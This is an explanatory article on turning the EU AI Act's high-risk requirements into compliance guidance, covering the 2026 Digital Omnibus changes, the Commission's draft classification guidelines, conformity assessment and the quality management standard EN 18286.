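# Turning the EU AI Act's requirements into compliance guidance, and what checklists cannot settle

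## The requirements for high-risk AI and the documents that explain them

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a short list of practices. "High-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores exams, may go on the market only if they meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, among other things. The Act sets lighter disclosure duties for chatbots and synthetic media, and a separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which many other systems run. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), an amending regulation, changed parts of the Act and postponed the high-risk requirements.

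The Act's requirements for high-risk AI are mostly goals. For example, a system has to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure. European standards, Commission guidelines, codes of practice and national handbooks are meant to make the law workable, but they differ a good deal in legal force. A company that confuses them can end up relying on a document that gives it no legal protection.

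### Two routes to high-risk status

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the Act with the 2026 changes marked up. Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk.

One route to high-risk status is through product safety law. An AI system is high-risk when it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* lists AI for robot-assisted surgery as an example. Under the amended definition, a safety component is one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software that serves only convenience, performance or non-safety quality control does not count unless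 its failure would endanger health and safety. For the sectors in Section B of Annex I, most of the Act does not apply directly, and each sector's own law has to incorporate the requirements. The Omnibus moved machinery into that group.

The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system on the list is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions in Article 6(3): it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. A provider decides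 alone whether the exemption applies, but must document the reasoning before sale, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to authorities on request.

### Providers and deployers

Most duties fall on the provider. This is the company or public body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider also defines the system's intended purpose, meaning the use it specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Article 8 ties every other requirement to that purpose.

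A deployer, such as the employer that buys the CV-sorting software or the school that buys the exam scorer, uses the system under its own authority in a professional capacity. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people with real authority, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A firm that turns a general-purpose assistant into a tool for ranking applicants could become a provider this way, perhaps without realizing it.

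### What the articles require

Articles 8 to 15 set requirements for the system, and Article 17 adds one for the provider's organisation. In nearly all of them, the Act uses a term without specifying how to measure it.

- Article 8, compliance: the system must meet the requirements in light of its intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A solution that satisfies the law one year may fall short a few years later.
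- Article 9, risk management: the provider must identify, evaluate and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. Whatever risk remains must be "acceptable".
- Article 10, data: training, validation and testing data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The provider must also examine the data for bias and take "appropriate" measures against it.
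- Article 11, technical documentation: before sale, the provider must draw up a file that demonstrates compliance, and then keep it current. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which makes this one of the least open of the requirements.
- Article 12, logging: the system must be able to record events automatically, with a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose".
- Article 13, transparency: the system must be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. Its instructions must state, among other things, its accuracy and its known limitations.
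- Article 14, human oversight: people must be able to oversee the system "effectively" while it is in use, through measures "commensurate with" its risks, autonomy and context.
- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: the system must achieve an "appropriate level" of all three and be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults.
- Article 17, quality management: the provider must run a documented system of policies and procedures, from design control to incident reporting, in proportion to the size of its organisation.

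These words are open to interpretation in different ways. "To the best extent possible" concerns effort, which a provider can document. "Effectively" concerns a result, so documented procedures prove little unless somebody has tested whether the overseers catch mistakes. "Appropriate" requires weighing competing considerations, and two careful people can weigh them differently.

### Why the Act leaves the detail to standards

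The open wording follows an old pattern in EU product law. Since the mid-1980s, under the New Approach, EU legislators have written "essential requirements" into law and left the technical detail to European standards bodies. For example, the law requires a toy to be safe, and a standard specifies how to test its edges. The AI Act applies the same method to software. In the recitals of the Omnibus (the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law), the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union describe standards as the source of "technical solutions" for providers.

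There are decent practical reasons for this. Article 15 has to cover both a surgical robot and an exam-scoring system, and no single accuracy figure would make sense for both. Experts can also revise a standard without lawmakers having to amend the Act.

The method is less suited to questions of fundamental rights. How sharp an edge may be is largely an engineering question, but how unequal a recruitment tool's error rates may be is also a political and moral one. CEN and CENELEC, which write the standards, are associations of national standards organisations and have no electoral mandate. The legislators evidently saw the problem, because Article 41 provides for the case where standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". Critics have also objected to the secrecy of the process. In November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission about this, according to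 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Conformity assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must demonstrate through a conformity assessment that the system meets the requirements. The assessment takes two main forms. In self-assessment, which the Act calls "internal control", the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation without outside involvement. In the other form, a notified body, an outside organisation officially designated for the task, examines them instead. The certificate it issues lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for an Annex I system, though the body can extend it after a reassessment.

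Providers rarely have a free choice between the two:

- For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, education and credit, Article 43 prescribes self-assessment. It does so whether or not any standard exists.
- For biometric systems, the provider may choose self-assessment only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Without them it must go to a notified body.
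- For Annex I products, the assessment follows the product's own law. Where that law lets a manufacturer avoid an outside check by applying harmonised standards, the manufacturer may do so only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the high-risk requirements.

Late standards therefore remove the self-assessment option for biometrics and for some products, as well as leaving providers short of advice. They don't change the procedure for a CV sorter, but its provider has to interpret "appropriate" alone.

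Whichever form of assessment applies, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and, under Article 47(4), assumes responsibility for compliance. That article makes no exception for systems that a notified body has approved. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check systems already on the market, can demand the documentation and order a correction or withdrawal.

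For most Annex III systems, the same company interprets the requirements, decides what satisfies them and declares that its system complies. The Commission could extend notified-body checks to these systems by delegated act, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether enough notified bodies exist.

### The legal force of each document

| Instrument | Who makes it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
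| The AI Act, as amended | Parliament and Council | Binding |
| Delegated acts | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Binding. They amend or supplement the Act where it allows this, for example by changing the exemptions in Article 6(3) |
| Implementing acts | Commission, with a committee of member states | Binding. They lay down uniform detail, for example on regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments) |
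| Common specifications | Commission, by implementing act | Presumption of conformity. A provider that departs from them must justify a solution at least equivalent |
| Harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | Voluntary. Presumption of conformity for the requirements they cover |
| Uncited standards | CEN, CENELEC and international bodies | Voluntary. No presumption, though they can support a provider's own case |
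| Codes of practice | Industry and other experts, with the Commission's encouragement | Voluntary. No presumption, but model providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate |
| Commission guidelines | Commission | Not binding. They give the Commission's reading of the Act, and member states must take them into account in their penalty rules |
| National guides | National authorities | Not binding. They indicate how one country's authority approaches the Act |

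The documents that explain the requirements differ mainly in whether following them gives a provider a presumption of conformity. If a provider follows a cited standard, its system is presumed to comply with the requirements that the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. A provider that follows only a guideline or a national guide has a respectable argument that its system complies, but no presumption. The Court of Justice has final authority over what the Act means and can reject the Commission's interpretation.

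Common specifications are the Commission's fallback when the standards process fails. Article 41 allows them only if the Commission has requested a standard and one of four conditions is met: no standards body accepts the request, the standard misses its deadline, it deals inadequately with fundamental rights, or it does not match the request. The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a standard covering the relevant requirements, and the Commission must expect none within a reasonable period. CEN and CENELEC have missed their deadlines, so one of the four conditions appears to be met. While drafting continues, it is harder to show that no reference is expected within a reasonable period. Once the Official Journal cites a standard covering the same requirements, the Commission must repeal the common specification.

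The Omnibus also moved some matters from binding to softer instruments. It removed the Commission's power to approve codes of practice by implementing act, on the ground that codes have "limited legal effect". It replaced a planned binding template for monitoring systems after sale with guidance, due by 2 September 2027. These changes give providers more flexibility but somewhat less certainty.

### The postponed dates

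The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems. The Omnibus regulation, whose official text the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Parliament adopted its position on the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July.

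Late standards are the most prominent of the stated reasons. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, later extended to August 2025, and CEN and CENELEC missed both dates, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025). By then one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union also blame the late arrival of common specifications, other guidance and national authorities. They argue that these delays together would have raised the cost of compliance too much to justify keeping the original date.

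The new dates are fixed, so the requirements for Annex III systems will apply in December 2027 even if the remaining standards are still missing.

Postponement also increases the number of systems that may never have to meet the requirements. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was sold before that date, the exemption also applies to later units of the same type and model. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

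### Four kinds of question

Providers use all these documents to answer four kinds of question, and some documents are more helpful than others. An exam-scoring system can serve as an example.

Some questions concern what a word means, such as whether software can "materially influence" the outcome if it only flags unusual marks for a teacher to review. Legislators can define such terms, guidelines can explain them with examples, and a court can settle disputes over them.

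Other requirements concern what steps to take, such as which tests to run, what to record, and who approves a new version. Standards and checklists work best for these because an outsider can usually verify that a step took place.

It is harder to determine what level of performance is enough. Article 9(8) requires the provider to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance and that suit the intended purpose, but the Act does not set those thresholds. Article 15(2) directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which can establish how to calculate the scorer's error rate but not how many wrongly failed pupils are too many.

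Finally, somebody has to decide whether this particular system is acceptable. Article 9(5) requires that the residual risk, for each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who judges it. The provider does so first and signs the declaration of conformity. An authority may later disagree, and a court may overrule them both. The exam scorer might pass every test its provider set and still make most of its remaining errors on pupils who write in a second language. Whether a school system should accept that depends on what the exam results are used to decide, whether pupils can appeal and how well teachers mark the same scripts. A standard written for every high-risk system cannot account for those details.

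## Commission guidelines: a draft on classification, and guidance on the requirements

A provider needs to know whether its system is high-risk before it can work out how accurate the system must be. Article 6(5) of the Act therefore required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification, with a "comprehensive list" of practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, fifteen weeks late and only for consultation. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft covers only whether a system is high-risk. Guidance on how to meet the requirements is to follow separately.

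### What the draft contains

The Commission split the draft into three documents. A five-page general part covers intended purpose and the definition of an AI system. The part on regulated products, *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), is about a dozen pages long. The part on the uses listed in Annex III is almost 150 pages long and consists mostly of short descriptions of systems that do or do not count as high-risk.

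Many of the descriptions come in pairs that differ in one feature. At an automated border gate, software that compares a traveller's face with the photo in the passport chip only verifies identity, and the European Commission leaves it outside the high-risk class. If the gate also compares the face with a criminal database, it becomes remote biometric identification, which is on the high-risk list. A provider can easily tell which case applies. For regulated products, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a legal newsletter's summary, highlights a contrast between collision detection and a feature that plays music in a toy. In July the Omnibus rewrote the definition of a safety component, so the Commission will have to check its product examples against the new text.

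### How the Commission reads the exemption

The Commission reads the Article 6(3) exemption for minor tasks narrowly because it is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. A system qualifies if it meets any one of the four conditions, and there is no separate test of whether it is risky. A provider whose system meets none of them therefore can't claim the exemption by arguing that the system is harmless. But the Commission also wants each condition read in light of the exemption's purpose, which is to exempt systems that do not "materially influence" a decision.

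For each condition, the European Commission gives cases on both sides of the line:

| Condition | Can be exempt | Not exempt under this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking documents, or labelling them "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving completed human work | Flagging errors or contradictions in a finished decision | Checking a decision and offering a substantially different one |
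| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Analysing completed benefit checks for quality control, without appraising staff | Comparing hiring decisions with earlier ones while evaluating the recruiters personally |
| Preparatory task | Giving a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines | Recommending or evaluating an outcome in the individual case |

A provider can't get around this by splitting a product into parts. Suppose one module converts CVs into structured data, another extracts qualifications and a third ranks the applicants. The first module might qualify for the exemption if a company sold it alone, but if the modules together influence who gets an interview, the Commission treats them as one high-risk system. It applies the same reasoning to AI agents that carry out linked actions. A component stays eligible only if it is genuinely separable and does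 not feed or structure output that materially influences the decision.

To claim the exemption, the provider has to explain in writing the system's intended purpose, why it is on the Annex III list, which condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. The Omnibus shortened the system's entry in the EU database. Market surveillance authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the requirements.

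### Human review does not change the class

The Commission rejects the argument, which companies often make, that a tool is low-risk because a person makes the final decision. A system is high-risk because of its intended purpose, and having a person review the output does not change that purpose. Article 14 also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if providing that oversight exempted a system from the high-risk requirements.

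A person's work can still matter under Article 6(3) as evidence of how small the system's task is. If an official reads every file in full and the software has only put the pages in order, the official's work helps to show that the software's task was procedural. The official's signature does not help to show this when the software has already recommended a refusal. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a law firm's note for employers, draws the same conclusion for recruitment, where a tool that materially influences the choice may be high-risk even if a manager makes that choice.

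### General-purpose systems

A chatbot that drafts text can also rank job applicants, but whether it is "intended" to do so depends on what its provider tells customers. In the general part of the draft, the European Commission takes the view that a provider intends high-risk uses if it markets a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude them, particularly where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Terms of service that forbid recruitment are not enough to exclude that use if the sales material shows the product shortlisting candidates.

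This is probably the boldest interpretation in the general part. The Act bases intended purpose on what the provider specifies and treats "reasonably foreseeable misuse" separately, and the Commission repeats that distinction two paragraphs earlier. Yet here the Commission uses foreseeability to help establish what the provider intended, and it counts a provider's silence against the provider. It has a good reason, since any provider could otherwise avoid the Act with vague marketing. A provider could reply that the legislators chose a test based on what the provider specifies, and that a general description specifies nothing. The Court of Justice might accept either argument.

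A lot of money could depend on whether an ordinary assistant was already high-risk when an employer turned it into a recruitment tool. The employer takes on the provider's duties under Article 25 only if the assistant was not. On the Commission's reading, a carelessly marketed assistant was high-risk from the start, so its developer would have had to meet the full set of requirements before the employer bought it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

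### A test case: the tool that audits recruiters

One example in the draft is a system that compares hiring decisions with earlier ones to find departures from company policy, and also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. The European Commission concludes that the system could meet the condition on decision patterns but can't use the exemption, because it profiles the recruiters. That conclusion is convincing on the facts given, because the Act never exempts a system that profiles people, including recruiters.

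The example is less helpful once the facts change a little. If the provider removed the personality evaluation and the tool only counted deviations for each named recruiter, the count would probably still be profiling. The Commission lists performance at work and behaviour among the things that profiling can evaluate, and its benefits example includes the condition that the system does not evaluate staff performance. Reporting deviations only for the whole department would probably avoid profiling the recruiters.

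The exemption is harder to justify for applicants than for recruiters. To find that a rejection departs from past practice, the tool needs some measure of how closely the applicant resembles people the company hired before, which may mean comparing their qualifications, experience and perhaps interview scores. That looks like an evaluation of personal aspects of the applicant, which would rule out the exemption however the tool treats recruiters. The Commission's assessment of the example covers only the recruiters. The Commission also says that such a system must not infer criteria from past decisions and propose a new assessment based on them. A tool that only flags deviations proposes no new assessment, but it can hardly detect a deviation without inferring something about the criteria.

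The example is also unclear about timing. The condition requires that a person has completed the assessment, which the Commission explains as having taken all the necessary steps, but the tool in the example runs "before recruitment is completed". These are consistent if the assessment means one interview and recruitment means the whole process, but the Commission does not say so. A provider of a real audit tool would learn from the example that the tool must not score recruiters, but would still need legal advice on the applicants and on when to run the tool.

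### Examples or rules

An example settles only the case it describes. Real products differ from the examples in some respect, and the provider has to decide whether the difference matters. The wording makes that decision harder. A tool that sorts visa files "could benefit" from the exemption provided that it does not rank documents in an evaluative way, hide any, label any as more or less useful, suggest next steps or assess credibility. A provider cannot tell from this list whether a harmless-looking feature that isn't on it, such as highlighting expiry dates, would be acceptable. The Commission warns that the examples are not exhaustive and may change.

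A general rule would also have problems. The Act already has the general phrase "narrow procedural task", and companies wanted guidance because they couldn't apply it. With another abstract definition, they would mostly be arguing about different words. A provider can at least learn from the visa example that sorting by document type is fine but sorting by usefulness is not. For common products such as CV screeners, a small company may need only a close example.

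The examples are most useful when the Commission also gives the reason for the result. The visa sorter example rests on the principle that a system stops being procedural once it makes a value judgement about material that matters to the decision. The provider can use that principle to reason that highlighting every expiry date in every file is probably procedural, while highlighting only suspicious dates is probably not.

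When an example conflicts with the explanation it accompanies, the provider is worse off than with either alone. The Commission states that sole traders count as natural persons even in their commercial activity, which matters because scoring a natural person's credit is high-risk. It then says that a system scoring the owner of a business with no separate legal personality does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. But a sole trader is usually liable for the debts of the business, so the score is about the person whichever data went into it. A lender could reasonably rely on either passage, and the Commission should state in the final version which one prevails.

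### The state of the guidelines in December 2026

The consultation was due to close on 23 June, but the Commission's service desk, a help site for companies, later gave the closing date as 23 July in *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The final guidelines do not appear to have been published by early December.

The guidelines on the requirements are further behind. Article 96(1)(a) requires the Commission, without setting a date, to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, on the supply-chain responsibilities in Article 25 and, since the Omnibus, on the deployer's duties in Article 26. In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission said it would develop eleven sets of guidance during 2026, including separate ones on the requirements, the obligations of providers and deployers, and the supply chain.

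With the year nearly over, there is little public sign of those three. The AI Board, which brings together the member states and advises the Commission on guidelines, met on 17 September and 18 November. In September it discussed AI literacy, the new transparency rules and their guidelines, and cooperation between market surveillance authorities, according to The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026). In November member states compared their experience with sandboxes and prohibited practices, and the Board endorsed new rules of procedure, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). Neither account mentions guidelines for high-risk systems. This is weak evidence, because short summaries leave much out and the Board also works through sub-groups, so a draft may well be circulating. Work on related documents has continued. Uuk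 (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission opened a draft template for fundamental rights impact assessments to comment until 15 January 2027.

The Board expects to meet next in early March 2027, nine months before the requirements apply to Annex III systems. The classification draft was published more than six months ago and has not yet been adopted. If a draft on the requirements appeared in March and took as long, it would still not be adopted in September.

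The delay matters more because most of the standards are late too. In the recitals of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union list guidance, along with standards and common specifications, as support that companies need in good time, and they tell the Commission to have it ready. Guidelines are meant to fill in where a standard is furthest behind, but they can do so only in part, because following them gives no presumption of conformity and doesn't let the provider of a biometric system self-assess.

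Guidelines on the requirements will also be harder to write than the draft on classification, which mostly explains what terms mean. If the Commission published an acceptable error rate for one exam-scoring system, providers of quite different systems would be tempted to copy it. An example of how a provider should choose and justify its own threshold would be safer, and probably more useful.

### Overlap with product law

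The Commission does have a deadline, 1 August 2027, for publishing guidelines on AI in products that already have their own safety law, such as medical devices and lifts. The guidelines must explain how a manufacturer can combine the Act's testing and documentation with what the product law already requires (Article 8(2)), and how it can include AI risks in its existing risk management (Article 9(10)) and quality management (Article 17(3)). By the following day, the Commission is also to adopt delegated acts that limit some of the Act's requirements for products whose own law protects people equally well. A manufacturer that plans its compliance work before the guidelines and delegated acts are published may do some work that turns out to be unnecessary.

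A shorter document of this kind, MDCG 2025-6, has existed for medical devices since June 2025. A sub-group of the AI Board wrote it with the Medical Device Coordination Group, the committee of national device authorities. It consists of questions and answers on how the Act fits with the EU's two regulations on medical devices and laboratory tests. For example, AI in a device is high-risk under the product route only if the device regulations require a notified body to assess the device. A manufacturer can also keep one technical file for both the Act and the device regulations.

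Such answers are helpful because the two laws set similar requirements in different terms, and a manufacturer could easily do the same work twice. The answers deal mainly with scope, procedure and paperwork. The manufacturer and its notified body still have to decide how many tumours a diagnostic tool may miss. The European Commission calls the document an initial set of answers and promises regular updates. It will need updating because the Omnibus has since changed both the definition of a safety component and the date on which the requirements apply.

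### What guidelines can do in law

The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard sensibly expects national authorities to follow them. Their non-binding status has different implications for different parties, however.

The leading case for national courts is *Grimaldi* (C-322/88), from 1989. Salvatore Grimaldi wanted compensation for a hand condition that was not on Belgium's list of occupational diseases. He relied on Commission recommendations that urged member states to adopt a wider European list. The Court of Justice held that recommendations could not give him enforceable rights, but that national judges must consider them, especially where they help to interpret national law or supplement binding EU law. By analogy, a judge in a dispute over the AI Act should consider the Commission's guidelines but can disagree with them.

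The analogy is imperfect because the EU treaty lists recommendations as a type of legal act but does not mention guidelines. In *Expedia* (C-226/11, 2012), the Court considered a Commission notice on which minor agreements between companies the Commission would not pursue under competition law. It held that a national competition authority may take the notice's thresholds into account but does not have to. A market surveillance authority could cite this judgment to justify departing from the AI guidelines.

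The Commission has less freedom to depart from its own texts. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (C-189/02 P and others, 2005), the Court held that when the Commission publishes guidelines on how it will set fines, it limits its own discretion and can't depart from them in an individual case without a good reason. This could matter under the AI Act, because the Omnibus gives the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, exclusive supervision of many systems whose developer also makes the underlying general-purpose model. The provider of such a system could hold the Commission to what it has published about enforcement. The provider would have a weaker case over a disputed reading of the Act, since the Commission has no power to change what the Act means.

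A provider will find it hard to challenge a guideline directly. In *Fédération bancaire française* (C-911/19), a 2021 case about guidelines from the European Banking Authority, the Court ruled out an action for annulment because the guidelines had no binding effect. National courts could still ask the Court whether the guidelines were valid. A provider that objects to the Commission's view of general-purpose systems would probably have to wait for a dispute with an authority and raise the objection there.

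The Act itself gives guidelines some weight only in relation to penalties. Under Article 99(1), member states must take guidelines issued under Article 96 into account when they lay down and apply their rules on penalties. The classification guidelines are issued under Article 6(5), which requires them to be "in line with Article 96", so they probably count as well, though a lawyer could argue the opposite. Authorities must also consider whether an infringement was intentional or negligent when they set a fine. A company that infringed the Act despite following a guideline would still have to fix its system, but it could argue for a small fine or none, whereas a company that ignored the guideline would have to explain why.

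## The quality management standard EN 18286 and how a standard gains legal effect

Unlike Commission guidelines, a harmonised standard can give a provider a presumption of conformity. EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, is so far the only AI Act standard that does. CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026, but the presumption began only in October, when the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal.

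### From request to citation

EN 18286 took almost three and a half years to get through seven steps:

1. Request: in May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on the future Act, and in June 2025 it replaced the request with one that matched the final text. The European Commission lists ten subjects, from risk management to conformity assessment.
2. Drafting: JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, writes the drafts. Experts join it through their national standards organisations.
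3. Public enquiry: anyone can comment on the draft through a national organisation. The enquiry on EN 18286 opened on 30 October 2025, according to the online reference site Longterm Wiki.
4. Formal vote: the national organisations approve or reject the final text. The catalogue entry in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that this vote closed on 11 June 2026.
5. Publication: Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), an entry in a policy database, gives 12 July 2026 as the date of adoption. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication on 30 July.
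6. Review: the Commission compares the standard with the Act and with its own request.
7. Citation: the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. For EN 18286 it used Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and Digital Policy Alert records the standard as applicable from 14 October 2026. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported.

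Only citation creates the presumption of conformity. On 23 July, the British standards body BSI described the standard as "providing presumption of conformity" in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), almost three months too early. The mistake probably hurt nobody, because the high-risk requirements don't apply until December 2027. It would matter more for a standard that CEN and CENELEC publish in November 2027, because the provider of a biometric system who relied on that standard before its citation would have no right to self-assess.

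The Commission took about three months to review and cite EN 18286. If the other standards take as long, CEN and CENELEC will have to publish them by early September 2027 for providers of Annex III systems to have a presumption of conformity when their obligations begin to apply.

### What the Commission checks

The Commission follows the drafting closely but does not write the text. In February 2026, replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, it reported that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They explain the law to the experts and have no vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts at once and found problems with their level of detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fit together.

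The Commission planned to use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC for the final review. A standard's requirements should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. The standard should also not contain interpretations of the law.

It is hard to satisfy all of these where the Act uses words such as "appropriate". A test of accuracy is not objectively verifiable without a threshold, and setting a threshold for "appropriate" accuracy means interpreting the law. Drafters can avoid the conflict by having each provider set and justify its own threshold, but that leaves open the choice that many providers wanted help with.

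Another criterion is that requirements should concern the product, not the maker's competence or resources. EN 18286 can hardly meet this, since it is about the company. The Commission cited it anyway, presumably because Article 17 itself regulates the provider's organisation.

After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can still object that it does not fully satisfy the requirements it is meant to cover. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

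### What EN 18286 requires of a company

Article 17 lists thirteen elements of a quality management system. As Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, sets out, the Commission's request required the standard to cover the whole article, including a compliance strategy, design controls, and tests before, during and after development. The draft that CEN put out for enquiry in October 2025 gives the structure, though the published version may differ in places:

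- Clause 4, the system as a whole: the provider identifies the legal requirements that apply, decides which of its AI systems the quality management system covers, and writes a strategy for complying.
- Clause 5, management: this covers the quality policy and the roles, responsibilities and authority of staff.
- Clause 6, planning: the provider sets measurable quality objectives and deals with anything that could stop the quality management system from working.
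- Clause 7, support: the subjects are resources, competence and communication.
- Clause 8, making the product: this is the longest chain of tasks, from risk, design and development through verification and validation to data management, environmental sustainability and product documentation.
- Clause 9, operation: the provider has to manage deployment, suppliers and changes to the system, monitor it after sale, report serious incidents and deal with nonconformities.
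- Clause 10, evaluation: the provider reviews and improves the quality management system itself.

Clause 4 also links the standard to the rest of the Act by requiring the provider to choose how it will show compliance with each requirement in Articles 9 to 15. The provider can use cited standards, common specifications, other standards or a solution of its own, in any combination. CEN gives the example of a company that makes AI fall detectors and relies on a technical solution it developed from its own risk assessment. Because most of the other standards are missing, many providers will also have to develop their own solutions.

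Companies that already follow ISO 9001, the general quality standard, or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, can extend their existing procedures to meet EN 18286, because the draft has annexes that match its clauses to both. ISO 9001's idea of quality includes what customers expect, while the draft defines quality as meeting the legal requirements. The European Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and its overall objective are different. In EN 18286, risk means the probability and severity of harm, including interference with people's fundamental rights. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 therefore gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

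### How Annex ZA connects the clauses to the law

Following a clause of a cited standard helps a provider legally only if the clause corresponds to a requirement in the Act. Annex ZA, at the back of EN 18286, maps the Act's requirements to the clauses that cover them. According to *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a note on the draft by the law firm CMS, the presumption of conformity extends to the requirements in that mapping and depends on following the mandatory clauses, which use the word "shall". The standard's guidance and examples may be useful, but a provider doesn't need to follow them for the presumption to apply.

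A clause can also go beyond the Act. The draft's clause on environmental sustainability, for example, has no obvious counterpart in Article 17.

It is slightly unclear whether the presumption in Article 40 covers Article 17. In the text that Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024, the presumption is that a high-risk system meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, whereas Article 17 is in a different section and places a duty on the provider. The European Commission treats Article 17 as a requirement for which a standard can give a presumption, and it would be surprising if a national authority disagreed.

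A presumption of conformity with Article 17 does not extend to the other articles. A company that makes a CV sorter could follow EN 18286 fully and still have to prove separately that the sorter is accurate enough and that recruiters can oversee it effectively.

### Good procedures and good results

If a company follows EN 18286, an authority investigating its exam-scoring system should be able to find records of who approved the current version, which tests preceded that approval, how the company handled complaints and what it changed afterwards. Without these records, it can be very hard to work out why a system went wrong or whether anyone had noticed.

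The standard is much less helpful for judging whether the exam scorer is good enough, and the definitions in CEN's draft show why. "Effectiveness" means the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results, and the provider sets the quality objectives. Controlling a risk means keeping it within "specified levels", but the definition doesn't set those levels. The draft also doesn't require severity to be expressed as a number.

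Suppose the provider decides that its scorer should agree with experienced teachers on 90 per cent of scripts. It runs the tests, finds 91 per cent agreement and documents everything. The quality management system has then been effective by the draft's definition. But 90 per cent may be far too low if the exam determines who may go to university, and a court could not judge that from the provider's target. The records would at least show who chose the figure and why.

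If a provider consulted the people affected, they could challenge a badly chosen target. Under the draft, verification of risks to fundamental rights "can include" such consultation, testing in real conditions and review by independent experts. Annex A describes how to consult, but it is informative, so a provider can follow the standard without following the annex. A provider would still be wise to ask pupils and schools whether 90 per cent is acceptable to them.

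### Smaller providers

Article 17(2) lets a provider scale its quality management system to the size of its organisation, as long as it keeps the rigour and level of protection the Act requires. The draft standard's introduction repeats this. In a company of five, one person could presumably hold several roles that a large manufacturer would spread across departments.

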